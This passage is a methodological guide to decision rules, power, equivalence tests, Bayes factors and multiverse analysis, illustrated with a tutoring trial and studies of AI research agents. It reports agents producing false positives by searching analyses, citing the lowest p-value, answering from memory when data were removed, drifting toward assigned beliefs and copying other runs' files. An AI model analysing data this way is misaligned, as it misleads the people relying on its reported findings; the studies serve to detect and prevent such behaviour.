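| Above 0, with 5 inside it | Weak conclusion: some gain, perhaps too small to matter |
| Contains both 0 and 5 | Inconclusive |
| Entirely between −5 and 5 | Null finding |
| Entirely below 5, but reaching −5 or lower | No worthwhile gain, possible harm |

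The rule must also cover failed runs, for example by giving no verdict if more than a tenth of the test scores are missing.

An agent that drafts its own decision rule might leave out the null finding. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 language models for hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own papers. The human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Proposing hypotheses isn't the same task as writing a decision rule, but it seems wise to check that the rule includes the null finding.

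Researchers often preregister a rule by depositing a dated copy before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for extending the practice to experiments on AI agents, which cost so little that a researcher could run one many times before registering it. The template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore reserves the confirmatory test for a model that no one has released yet. It also covers the sample size, the exact tests and how the researcher will interpret the results. An agent working on a downloaded file has a similar problem, because the outcomes are already on its disk. It can at least save its rule before opening them, so that the log shows which came first.

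### Power and expected precision

Suppose the trial has 50 pupils in each group, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the true effect, is

20 × √(2/50) = 4

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on either side of the estimate. The district therefore knows before anyone sits a test that its interval will be about 16 points wide. That is too wide to fit between −5 and 5, so this trial cannot produce a null finding even if tutoring does nothing. It can support the programme only if the estimate reaches about 13.

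Power is the probability of a statistically significant result when the true effect has a given size. In this trial, an estimate is significant if it is more than 7.8 points from zero. If tutoring really adds 5 points, only 24% of trials this size would produce a significant estimate. Analysts usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, or about 11 points in this trial. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance and another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed that threshold. To detect a 5-point effect 80% of the time, the standard error would have to be about 1.8 (5/2.8), which requires about 250 pupils per group.

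The district's rule also involves a 5-point threshold, so power against zero is not quite enough. The next table gives the chance of each verdict under the rule (rounded, using the normal approximation).

| Pupils per group | True gain | Supported | Weak conclusion | Inconclusive | Null finding | No worthwhile gain, possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 2% | 74% | 0% | 24% |
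| 50 | 5 | 3% | 21% | 74% | 0% | 3% |
| 50 | 10 | 24% | 47% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 3% | 18% | 60% | 20% |
| 250 | 5 | 3% | 77% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 250 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The small trial comes out inconclusive 74% of the time whether the true gain is 0 or 5. The large trial distinguishes these two cases much better, but if the gain is exactly 5, it will usually end in a weak conclusion. Adding pupils won't change that, because an interval centred near 5 will almost always contain 5.

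The same arithmetic works after a study, if the analyst calculates the smallest detectable effect from the standard error and not from the observed effect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift between language models, found a difference of 0.009 with 172 cases. Its smallest detectable effect was about 0.033, so it could not distinguish a difference that small from none. Detecting 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many cases, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size.

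A tiny sample can easily make a decision rule impossible to satisfy. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that its preregistered criterion could not be met with the planned sample of five items, whatever the effect. If an analyst only counts how many of five items improved, even five out of five gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. The researchers extended the sample to 12 items and found it less sensitive than the first five had led them to expect, because the new items varied more. Power calculations from small pilots therefore deserve some suspicion.

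A study can go ahead with low statistical power if it tells readers about it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports power estimates made before its experiments, one as low as 19%, and uses them to show where an inconclusive result was likely.

### Why "not significant" is not a null finding

Suppose the trial with 50 pupils per group gives the interval from −3 to 13, which is inconclusive under the rule. A useless programme would fail to reach significance 95% of the time, but a programme worth 5 points would also fail 76% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result raises the probability that the programme is useless only from 50% to 56%. With 250 pupils per group, it would rise to 82%, because a programme worth 5 points would fail to reach significance much less often.

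Tanboga collects suggestions from the biostatistician Frank Harrell for summarising an underpowered trial honestly, the bluntest of which is "The money was spent."

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can establish a null finding because it starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter, and asks whether the data contradict it. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test tries to reject a loss of 5 or more and the other a gain of 5 or more. The analyst calculates

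(estimate + 5) / standard error and (5 − estimate) / standard error

and concludes that the effect is too small to matter if both exceed 1.645, the one-sided 5% cut-off. This gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The rule above uses a 95% interval and is a little stricter.

For the interval from −3 to 13, the two test values are 2.5 and 0. The data rule out a loss of 5 points but not a gain of 5, so the test is inconclusive. For the interval from −2 to 2, both values are about 4.9, so the null finding stands. Bao and colleagues used these tests to support their claims that effects were absent.

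Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that the effect matters. The intervals from 6 to 12 and from −3 to 13 both fail it.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 6 in favor of an effect means the data were six times as probable with the effect as without it. Many analysts treat anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, and stricter ones use 1/10 and 10.

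"There is an effect" predicts nothing until someone specifies how large effects tend to be. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If d is the estimate and s its standard error, the factor is then

√(s² / (s² + τ²)) × exp[(d²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²))]

With τ set to 5 points, the interval from −3 to 13 gives a Bayes factor of 1.0, so the data favour neither side. The interval from −2 to 2 gives a Bayes factor of 0.2, so the data favour the null hypothesis of no effect by 5 to 1.

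The weakness of this method is that the result depends on τ. If the analyst sets τ to 30, the interval from −3 to 13 gives 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, even though the estimate is still 5 points. The data are the same, but the rival hypothesis now predicts very large gains, which didn't appear. An agent could turn an inconclusive finding into a null finding this way without noticing, so the decision rule should fix τ too.

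Another Bayesian method compares the effect with a region of practical equivalence, here −5 to 5, instead of with exactly zero. The analyst checks whether the range of probable effects lies inside the region, outside it or across its edge. If the analyst assumes beforehand that every effect size is equally plausible, this amounts to comparing an ordinary confidence interval with the margin.

### Sequential tests

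A sequential test decides after each batch of data whether to stop. The classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, compares two specific effects, say 5 points and 0. If the district accepts a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 5 and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 0, it stops in favour of 5 once the data are 16 times as probable under 5 as under 0 (0.80/0.05), and in favour of 0 once that ratio falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). It recruits more pupils while the ratio is between 0.21 and 16.

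In Wald's test, researchers keep collecting data until the likelihood ratio reaches one of two boundaries, so the test has no inconclusive verdict. A trial can still end inconclusively if the money runs out before then. For the interval from −3 to 13, the ratio is 2.2, which is far from both boundaries.

### Where the methods disagree

The table applies the methods to five results. The interval from 0.1 to 3.9 is new and would require about 850 pupils per group. The last column assumes that the sequential trial was still running at that point.

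| 95% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test | Bayes factor (τ = 5) | Sequential ratio (5 against 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | Effect | Undecided | Over 1 million: effect | Over 1 million: gain |
| 1 to 7 | Effect | Undecided | 6.6: effect | 25: gain |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Effect | Too small to matter | 1.5: undecided | 0.07: no gain |
| −2 to 2 | Undecided | Too small to matter | 0.2: no effect | Below 0.001: no gain |
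| −3 to 13 | Undecided | Undecided | 1.0: undecided | 2.2: continue |

All the methods are inconclusive for the interval from −3 to 13. They disagree on the interval from 0.1 to 3.9 because they test different hypotheses. The significance test rejects an effect of exactly zero, while the equivalence test rejects an effect of 5 or more, and both rejections are correct if the true gain is 2. The Bayes factor is inconclusive because an estimated gain of 2 fits "no effect" and "effects of around 5" about equally badly. The sequential test accepts "no gain" because 2 is closer to 0 than to 5. For the interval from 1 to 7, it accepts a gain of 5 because the midpoint, 4, is closer to 5 than to 0, although the probability that the true gain is at least 5 is only 0.26.

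The district asked whether the gain is big enough to pay for. The equivalence test is the useful one for that question, and under it a range of 0.1 to 3.9 is a null finding. An agent that chooses its method after seeing this result could report nearly any verdict.

### Repeated looks at the data

Suppose an analyst tests for significance after every 50 pupils per group, up to 250, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If tutoring has no effect, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%, because each test is another chance for random variation to produce a p-value below 0.05. Requiring p below about 0.016 at all five tests brings the overall chance back to 5%. Many trials use a very strict threshold early and relax it to about 0.04 by the last test.

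An effect that appears in early results can disappear with more data. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, one effect was 0.054 (p = 0.021) at 12 items but −0.005 (p = 0.65) at the full 25.

Trying several analyses on a fixed sample causes the same problem. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and several versions of Gemma 4, on randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its statistical adjustments, with access to the resulting estimates, and then reported whether the effect was significant. Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments ended in a false positive.

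The tested remedy was to release the data in batches and make the model commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch. False positives fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The models' first analyses, which involved no searching, had a false positive rate of 7.5% overall, so something other than the search probably accounts for the remaining excess over 5%. Setting some batches aside for exploration would also be safe, but it wastes data. In a separate comparison, setting batches aside made intervals 2% to 7% wider than using no adjustment, while committing to each analysis in advance made them 13% to 17% narrower.

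The Bayes factor after 250 pupils is the same however often anyone looked at the data, so some Bayesians argue that repeated looks need no correction. But repeated looks can still raise the error rate. If there is no effect, an analyst who continues until the Bayes factor reaches 3 may reach that threshold up to a third of the time. With a threshold of 20, the limit is 5%.

It is safer to stop when the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for tests of language models, stopping once a 97% interval for the model's score is less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, it would have cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%, and the scores changed by 0.6 points on average. When success is rare, a short run of failures can produce a misleadingly narrow interval around zero,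 so the software treats the interval as five times its actual width if the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### When to gather more data

More data are worth collecting if they cost less than they are likely to save. One example uses the interval from −3 to 13 and the previous section's costs, where an inconclusive finding costs 1 and the thresholds are 0.9 for support and 0.25 for refutation.

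Suppose the district can add 50 pupils to each group, and every effect size was equally plausible before the trial. The larger sample would have a 10% chance of supporting the claim and a 25% chance of refuting it. Allowing for the chance that the new verdict is wrong, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.825, so the extra pupils are worth recruiting if they cost less than 0.175 on the same scale. Adding 200 pupils to each group gives a 63% chance of a new verdict and reduces the expected loss by about 0.46. No amount of data can reduce it by more than 1, the loss from an inconclusive finding. If the cheapest useful sample costs more than that, the district should report the result as inconclusive now.

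This calculation assumes a sound design, because a flawed design requires a different experiment rather than a larger sample. King describes a robot called Adam that studied yeast genes and chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses.

Language models seem to be poor at deciding when to repeat a measurement and when to test something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave each of five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated molecules. Each measurement could test a new candidate or repeat an old one. On the main task, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner from a single measurement. All five ended with a worse pick than a script that just guessed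 at small changes to its best candidate. The three models that repeated most seem to have run short of new candidates to try, because giving them a list of untried ones reduced their repeats, while giving them a tidy summary of their results hardly did.

Agents can also keep querying after recognising that it is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that unaided agents rarely stopped to answer, even after judging five results from a failing source to be useless. Giving them a budget mostly made them stop at the deadline.

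### Are fixed cut-offs arbitrary?

Critics of decision rules object that evidence is continuous, so no threshold, including 0.05, is special. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), Blakeley McShane, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, gives the example of a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a replication with a p-value of 0.19. He says the two are entirely compatible, though only the first is "significant." If the studies are the same size and find effects in the same direction, the p-value for the difference between them is about 0.29, which supports his point.

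The objection is right that 0.05 is a convention, and the 95% interval in the tutoring rule comes from the same convention. But someone who has to act needs a threshold, and can set one by weighing the harm from each kind of error. A support threshold of 0.9 means checking whether the lower end of an 80% interval reaches 5 points, which is a looser test than the 95% interval. A wrong choice also matters least near the threshold, because the expected loss doesn't jump when the verdict changes. At a probability of exactly 0.9, support and "inconclusive" have the same expected loss, and at 0.89 the wrong choice adds 0.1.

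Significance cut-offs mislead people who compare verdicts instead of estimates. If the true gain is 5 points in both of two districts, and each runs a trial with 250 pupils per group, exactly one trial will be significant about 32% of the time. A reader who sees only the verdicts will look for a difference between the districts that may not exist.

### Do language models treat 0.05 as a cliff?

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested this in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. They described imaginary studies to twelve models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, changed only the p-value, and asked each version of each question 100 times. In one study, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The prediction question was whether a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A than on B, with "cannot be determined" as a fourth option.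 The decision question was whether to advise physicians to use A, advise them to use B, or tell them there was no difference. They count A as the correct answer at every p-value. If all differences were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051.

The table shows how often some of the models chose A. It includes o3-mini, a reasoning model that the researchers added later.

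| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Decision, p = 0.049 | Decision, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

On the prediction question, seven of the original twelve models fell from nearly 100 to 4 or fewer when the p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.051. Caution could justify answering "cannot be determined", but not such a sudden switch to it. Nor does caution justify the answers to the decision question. At 0.051, Gemini 1.5 Pro advised in 93 of 100 runs that there was no difference between the drugs, treating a fairly strong result as a null finding.

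Adding warnings about p-values to the prompt mostly did not help. When the prompt included the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, GPT-4o's correct predictions at p = 0.051 fell from 31 to 3. Including only the principle against relying solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold raised o3-mini's correct predictions from 0 to 37 but made several other models worse.

All of these models are now obsolete, and they had to choose a single option without running any analysis. Newer experiments let agents work with real files, but they mostly weaken or remove the signal instead of shrinking the sample, and that ought to be easier to notice than low power.

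*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and on copies in which every column had been shuffled to destroy all relationships. The agent sometimes still reported a strong relationship in the shuffled copies. In some runs it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. The paper also tested the agent on versions in which the predictors explained just 1% of the variation in the outcome. For two of the datasets, on football red cards and mortgage lending, the agent's average answer was still on the "yes" side. A large sample can make even a 1% relationship significant, and no one had given the agent a smallest effect of interest.

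Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, removed the evidence from biology datasets and asked agents the same questions again. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1, which identifies the endothelial cells that line blood vessels, from the file and asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still answered "PECAM1", as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked it correct. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of cases met all three criteria: the agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when the researchers reversed it.

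## Checking whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses

A decision rule turns an interval into a verdict, but a different analysis of the same data would have produced a different interval, and the difference can be large. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of the spread. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies,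 and the results pointed in both directions. Coding every identifiable decision in the teams' work still left more than 95% of the variation in their results unexplained.

### What one interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate might change if researchers had tested different pupils, but not how much it would change if they had analysed the same pupils differently. In the tutoring trial, the analyst has to choose which of two tests to use, whether to adjust for last year's scores, and what to do about pupils who moved away. Suppose three defensible combinations of these choices give gains of 9, 5 and 1 points, each with a standard error of 1.5. The intervals are 6 to 12, 2 to 8 and −2 to 4. Under the district's rule, those are a supported claim, a weak conclusion and a null finding. Each interval is only 6 points wide, so an agent that ran just one of the analyses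 would see no sign that its conclusion depended on which one it chose.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, split the uncertainty in two:

total variance = average variance within one analysis + variance between analyses

In the example, the first part is 1.5², or about 2.3, and the second is about 10.7, so the choice of analysis accounts for over 80% of the total variance. Testing four times as many pupils would halve the width of every interval, but the total standard deviation would fall only from 3.6 to 3.4.

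### What happens when AI agents repeat an analysis

An agent can redo an analysis in minutes, whereas a many-analyst study takes months to organise. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 agent runs on three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools make programmers slower, and American survey data on whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, and all were told exactly which quantity to estimate. Of the five personas used, one was neutral, one was sceptical of the hypothesis, one was convinced of it, and two were told to look for support for it. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%.

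Runs that passed the audit still disagreed, and on the television question their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for the persona with the strongest instructions than for the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of that gap came from the instructions. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed modestly from each other.

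These support rates are hard to interpret because "not supported" also covered inconclusive and contradictory evidence. Tutoring intervals of −2 to 2 and −3 to 13 would both count as "not supported", though only the first is a null finding. A two-way verdict can also exaggerate disagreement, because two agents with almost the same estimate may fall on opposite sides of the significance cut-off. A support rate of 50% could therefore mean that agents contradict one another or that they all found the same borderline effect, and readers need the estimates to tell which.

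Miao and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The prompts stated a belief and asked for a rigorous analysis, without asking for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. On the immigration data, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views on immigration.

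As a control, they shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two camps still differed by 0.008, or 40% of the gap on the real data, and that difference can only have come from the agents' choices.

Reviewers passed most of these analyses. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 final reports. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics rated each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. But the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They also saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 models the agent had discarded. The pass rates are therefore better evidence that selective reporting is hard to spot than that the analyses were sound.

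Beliefs alone clearly changed the results here, but hardly did in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is that the agents here saw their estimates repeatedly. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew over the later rounds, as they saw their estimates and chose what to try next, and grew again when they picked a model to report. Each round's instructions also reminded the agent of its perspective.

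### The m-value

A reader who sees only one reported analysis may want to know how unusual it is. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, which compares a reported result with those of other acceptable analyses of the same data. They estimate it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas for the question. For immigration, these were one in favour, one against and one with no stated view.
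2. Twenty agents with each persona fit 100 models apiece, and the system logs every model, including those the agents discard. This gave about 6,000.
3. AI reviewers repair or reject models with serious errors, which left 4,392.
4. For a reported result t, the analyst finds the share of the remaining results that are at or below t and the share at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share:

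m(t) = 2 × min(share ≤ t, share ≥ t)

If 1.5% of acceptable analyses of the tutoring trial gave a gain at least as large as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.03. If people chose at random which acceptable analysis to report, about 5% of reported results should have an m-value below 0.05. Among 897 results from human teams on the immigration question, 13.5% had an m-value that low. The whole comparison set cost about $100.

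A small m-value shows that an analysis is unusual. The analyst may have chosen it to suit a belief, or it may simply be better than the rest. A large m-value isn't reassuring either, because a result can fall in the middle of the spread even when the analyses reach opposite conclusions.

The spread of results is more useful for deciding whether a question is settled. The middle 95% of the immigration results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, so acceptable analyses supported both a significant negative effect and a significant positive one. In units of the effect, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Some of the extra width is due to chance, because the analyses used different countries and survey years and would have differed somewhat anyway. Even so, an agent that had this range and no grounds for discarding one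 side of it should report the result as inconclusive.

### Two checks against shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues turned the shuffled copies described in the previous section into a routine test. For each of eleven datasets, their agent analysed the real and shuffled data 100 times each and scored its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Each run included a change that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns, meaningless column names, or a remark that the answer was probably yes or probably no.

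The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws 100 scores at random from the real-data scores, allowing repeats, averages them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of those averages at or below 50, and the dataset passes if the p-value is under 0.05.

The Overlap check compares the scores on real and shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

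Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed curves of how the two sets of scores are distributed, and the integral is the area that lies under both curves. This overlap is 0 if the two sets are completely separate and 1 if their distributions are identical. As a rough example, suppose 10% of the real-data scores are below 25, 20% are between 25 and 50, and 70% are above 50, while for shuffled data the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Adding the smaller share from each band gives an overlap of 0.4. A dataset passes if its overlap is below 0.2.

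| | Overlap check passed | Overlap check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes check passed | The positive conclusion is stable | The positive conclusion may not come from the data |
| Yes check failed | Some signal, but too little for a "yes" | No evidence for a positive conclusion |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check.

| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Passed |
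|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' looks and student ratings | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Skin tone and red cards | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Nut-cracking by chimpanzees | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Gender and mortgage approval | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Student-teacher ratio and school performance | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Contests between monkey groups | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
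| Feminine hurricane names and precautions | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Page layout and reading with dyslexia | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Children and extramarital affairs | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Children's use of social information | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Each of the eleven questions got a "yes" in at least one run, so a user who ran the agent once could have gotten a positive answer to any of them. The prompt told the agent to answer "no" when evidence of a relationship was lacking, so the low scores again mix inconclusive results with negative ones and are not null findings.

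On the second check, Overlap, the mortgage result is stronger than the school result, even though the school result looks stronger on the real data alone, with a higher average (55.8 against 53.5) and a smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.02). The shuffled mortgage scores clustered around 30, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and few real-data scores fell among them. The school scores varied more on both the real and the shuffled data, and many real-data runs scored as low as shuffled ones.

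The school conclusion is probably better described as "unstable", although by the table of outcomes it may not come from the data. The agent's runs reached opposite conclusions, but it was clearly responding to something, since the real data raised the average score by 39 points, compared with 24 for mortgages.

The mortgage result only just passes. Its overlap of 0.102 would fail a limit of 0.1, and its p-value depends on the number of runs. With the same average and spread, 25 runs would give a p-value of about 0.15. More runs would lower the p-value without adding any information about mortgages, so it shows only that the agent leans towards "yes" and doesn't measure the evidence about lending. An average of 53 is a very slight lean, and the results from both datasets look more inconclusive than positive.

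Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is would take less work than rerunning the analysis, but in a test by Rewolinski and colleagues, the agent's predictions were too inaccurate to replace the reruns. The agent read another agent's code and conclusion, then predicted how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a higher score. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most predictions were between 30 and 70 whatever the true number.

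### A procedure for a research agent

The agent should list the reasonable choices before it sees any estimates. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) built a system that does this for published papers. One agent lists the options for each decision, such as which cases to include or how to define the outcome. A second agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A third agent runs the analyses only after the options are rated, and a fourth checks the code. The system cost $28 to $96 per paper.

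Each run should then use a random combination of the valid options, because agents that choose for themselves tend strongly to make the same choices. In an earlier experiment, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of stock market data and asked how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 OpenAI agents. A simple vote would therefore have reported a rise if the agents were Claude and a fall if they were OpenAI's.

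Some runs should use a different company's model. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah took prompts and settings that had produced a false result on one model and tried them on the next model released. The false result did not reappear about 73% of the time. Harmless changes, such as renaming columns, are also worth including. Swapping column names, as Rewolinski and colleagues also did, is best avoided because an agent that trusts the labels will analyse the wrong variable. The runs must also be kept apart, because in Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that could access one another's files copied them.

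The agent also needs to run its analysis repeatedly on shuffled data. For the tutoring trial, it can randomly reassign the "tutored" label among pupils before each run. About one run in 20 should then be significant by chance. If four or more out of 20 are, which would happen less than 2% of the time with sound methods, the agent's results on the real data deserve little trust.

The amount of disagreement that should make a finding inconclusive depends on the costs of error. If the analyst has no reason to prefer any of the analyses, the probability that the claim is true is the average of the probabilities they give. In the tutoring example, the claim has a probability of 0.996 under an analysis with an interval of 6 to 12, and 0.004 under one with an interval of −2 to 4. The table applies the costs from the section on thresholds, including the option of a weak conclusion, to different mixtures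 of analyses with these two results.

| Share of analyses that give −2 to 4 | Average probability | Cheapest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | Support |
| 1 in 20 | 0.95 | Support |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | Weak conclusion |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | Inconclusive |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | Inconclusive |
| 4 in 5 | 0.20 | Refute |

With these penalties, the system can report full support for the claim when up to about 6% of analyses point the other way, and a weak conclusion when up to about 20% do. Beyond that, the finding is inconclusive until roughly three quarters of the analyses contradict the claim. Agreement among imprecise analyses doesn't make the finding conclusive. If every run gives a range of −3 to 13, the average probability is still 0.50.

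Ten runs are a reasonable start, because for eight of the eleven datasets, 5 to 10 runs gave the same classification as the full 100 more than 95% of the time. The red-card data needed about 15 runs, the school data more than 50 and the mortgage data about 100, so an agent whose first ten runs disagree should expect to need many more.

Ten matching runs are slightly too few for full support under these penalties. If every rate of disagreement was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after ten matching runs is 1 in 12 (8%), and a weak conclusion has the lowest expected penalty. After 15 matching runs, the expected rate is 1 in 17 (6%), which is just low enough for full support. Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 each, so 15 of them would cost about $25.

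The agent should apply the decision rule mechanically to each run instead of writing a new judgement each time. Rewolinski and colleagues compared the stages of an analysis and found that the choice of main variables was the most stable and the final conclusion was the least stable.

### Some analyses are better than others

Averaging treats every analysis as equally likely to be right, which is often false. In the earlier tutoring example, the interval was 6 to 12 without the pupils who skipped sessions and −2 to 4 with them. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start. Dropping pupils who skipped sessions probably removes the less motivated ones, and only from the tutored group, so the groups no longer match. That is a good reason to discard the first analysis, which leaves a null finding. Gao and Xiao's system rejected one published paper's main sample for this kind of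 flaw.

Critics of large many-analysis projects have objected to the mix of analyses they include. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a project that covered 3.6 billion combinations of choices, and Auspurg's objection that the project overstated the uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that Breznau and colleagues' teams tested several hypotheses, since they could choose among different measures of immigration and six outcomes, from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, not to find the best test.

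The study measured how much results vary in practice, which can be more than the uncertainty about any one well-defined question. An agent should therefore separate results by the question they answer before it counts disagreements. For example, the trading-volume results don't conflict, because the value of shares traded can rise while their number falls if the price goes up. An agent shouldn't report those results as inconclusive, since the data are enough to answer both questions.

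Screening out bad analyses also takes judgement. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), Gao and Xiao's system listed 1,857 options for ten papers and rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. They used a single AI auditor once per paper, and acknowledge that other agents might have rated the options differently. One safeguard is to reach a verdict with and without the questionable analyses, and to report a firm conclusion only if the two agree. A list drawn up in advance can also miss choices. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng point out that about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the prepared categories.

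Analyses that pass good screening often still disagree widely. Across Gao and Xiao's ten papers, the share of retained analyses that found a significant result in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%. For one paper, it was 58% with the published definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative. A low share can also reflect imprecision rather than conflicting estimates. For another paper, 95% of the analyses agreed on the direction but only 3% were significant, mainly because the appropriate standard errors were larger than the published ones.

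### Agents can agree and still be wrong

Rerunning an analysis with AI agents reveals uncertainty only where the agents make different choices. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study fitted a straight-line trend to the market data. In the human study it imitated, 58% of teams used relative changes instead, which no agent tried. The agents may have favored trends because of their instructions, but either way they varied less than the human teams.

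Memory is another source of false agreement. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents repeated published findings they remembered from training instead of analysing the data. Renaming the columns helps somewhat because it makes the dataset harder to recognise.

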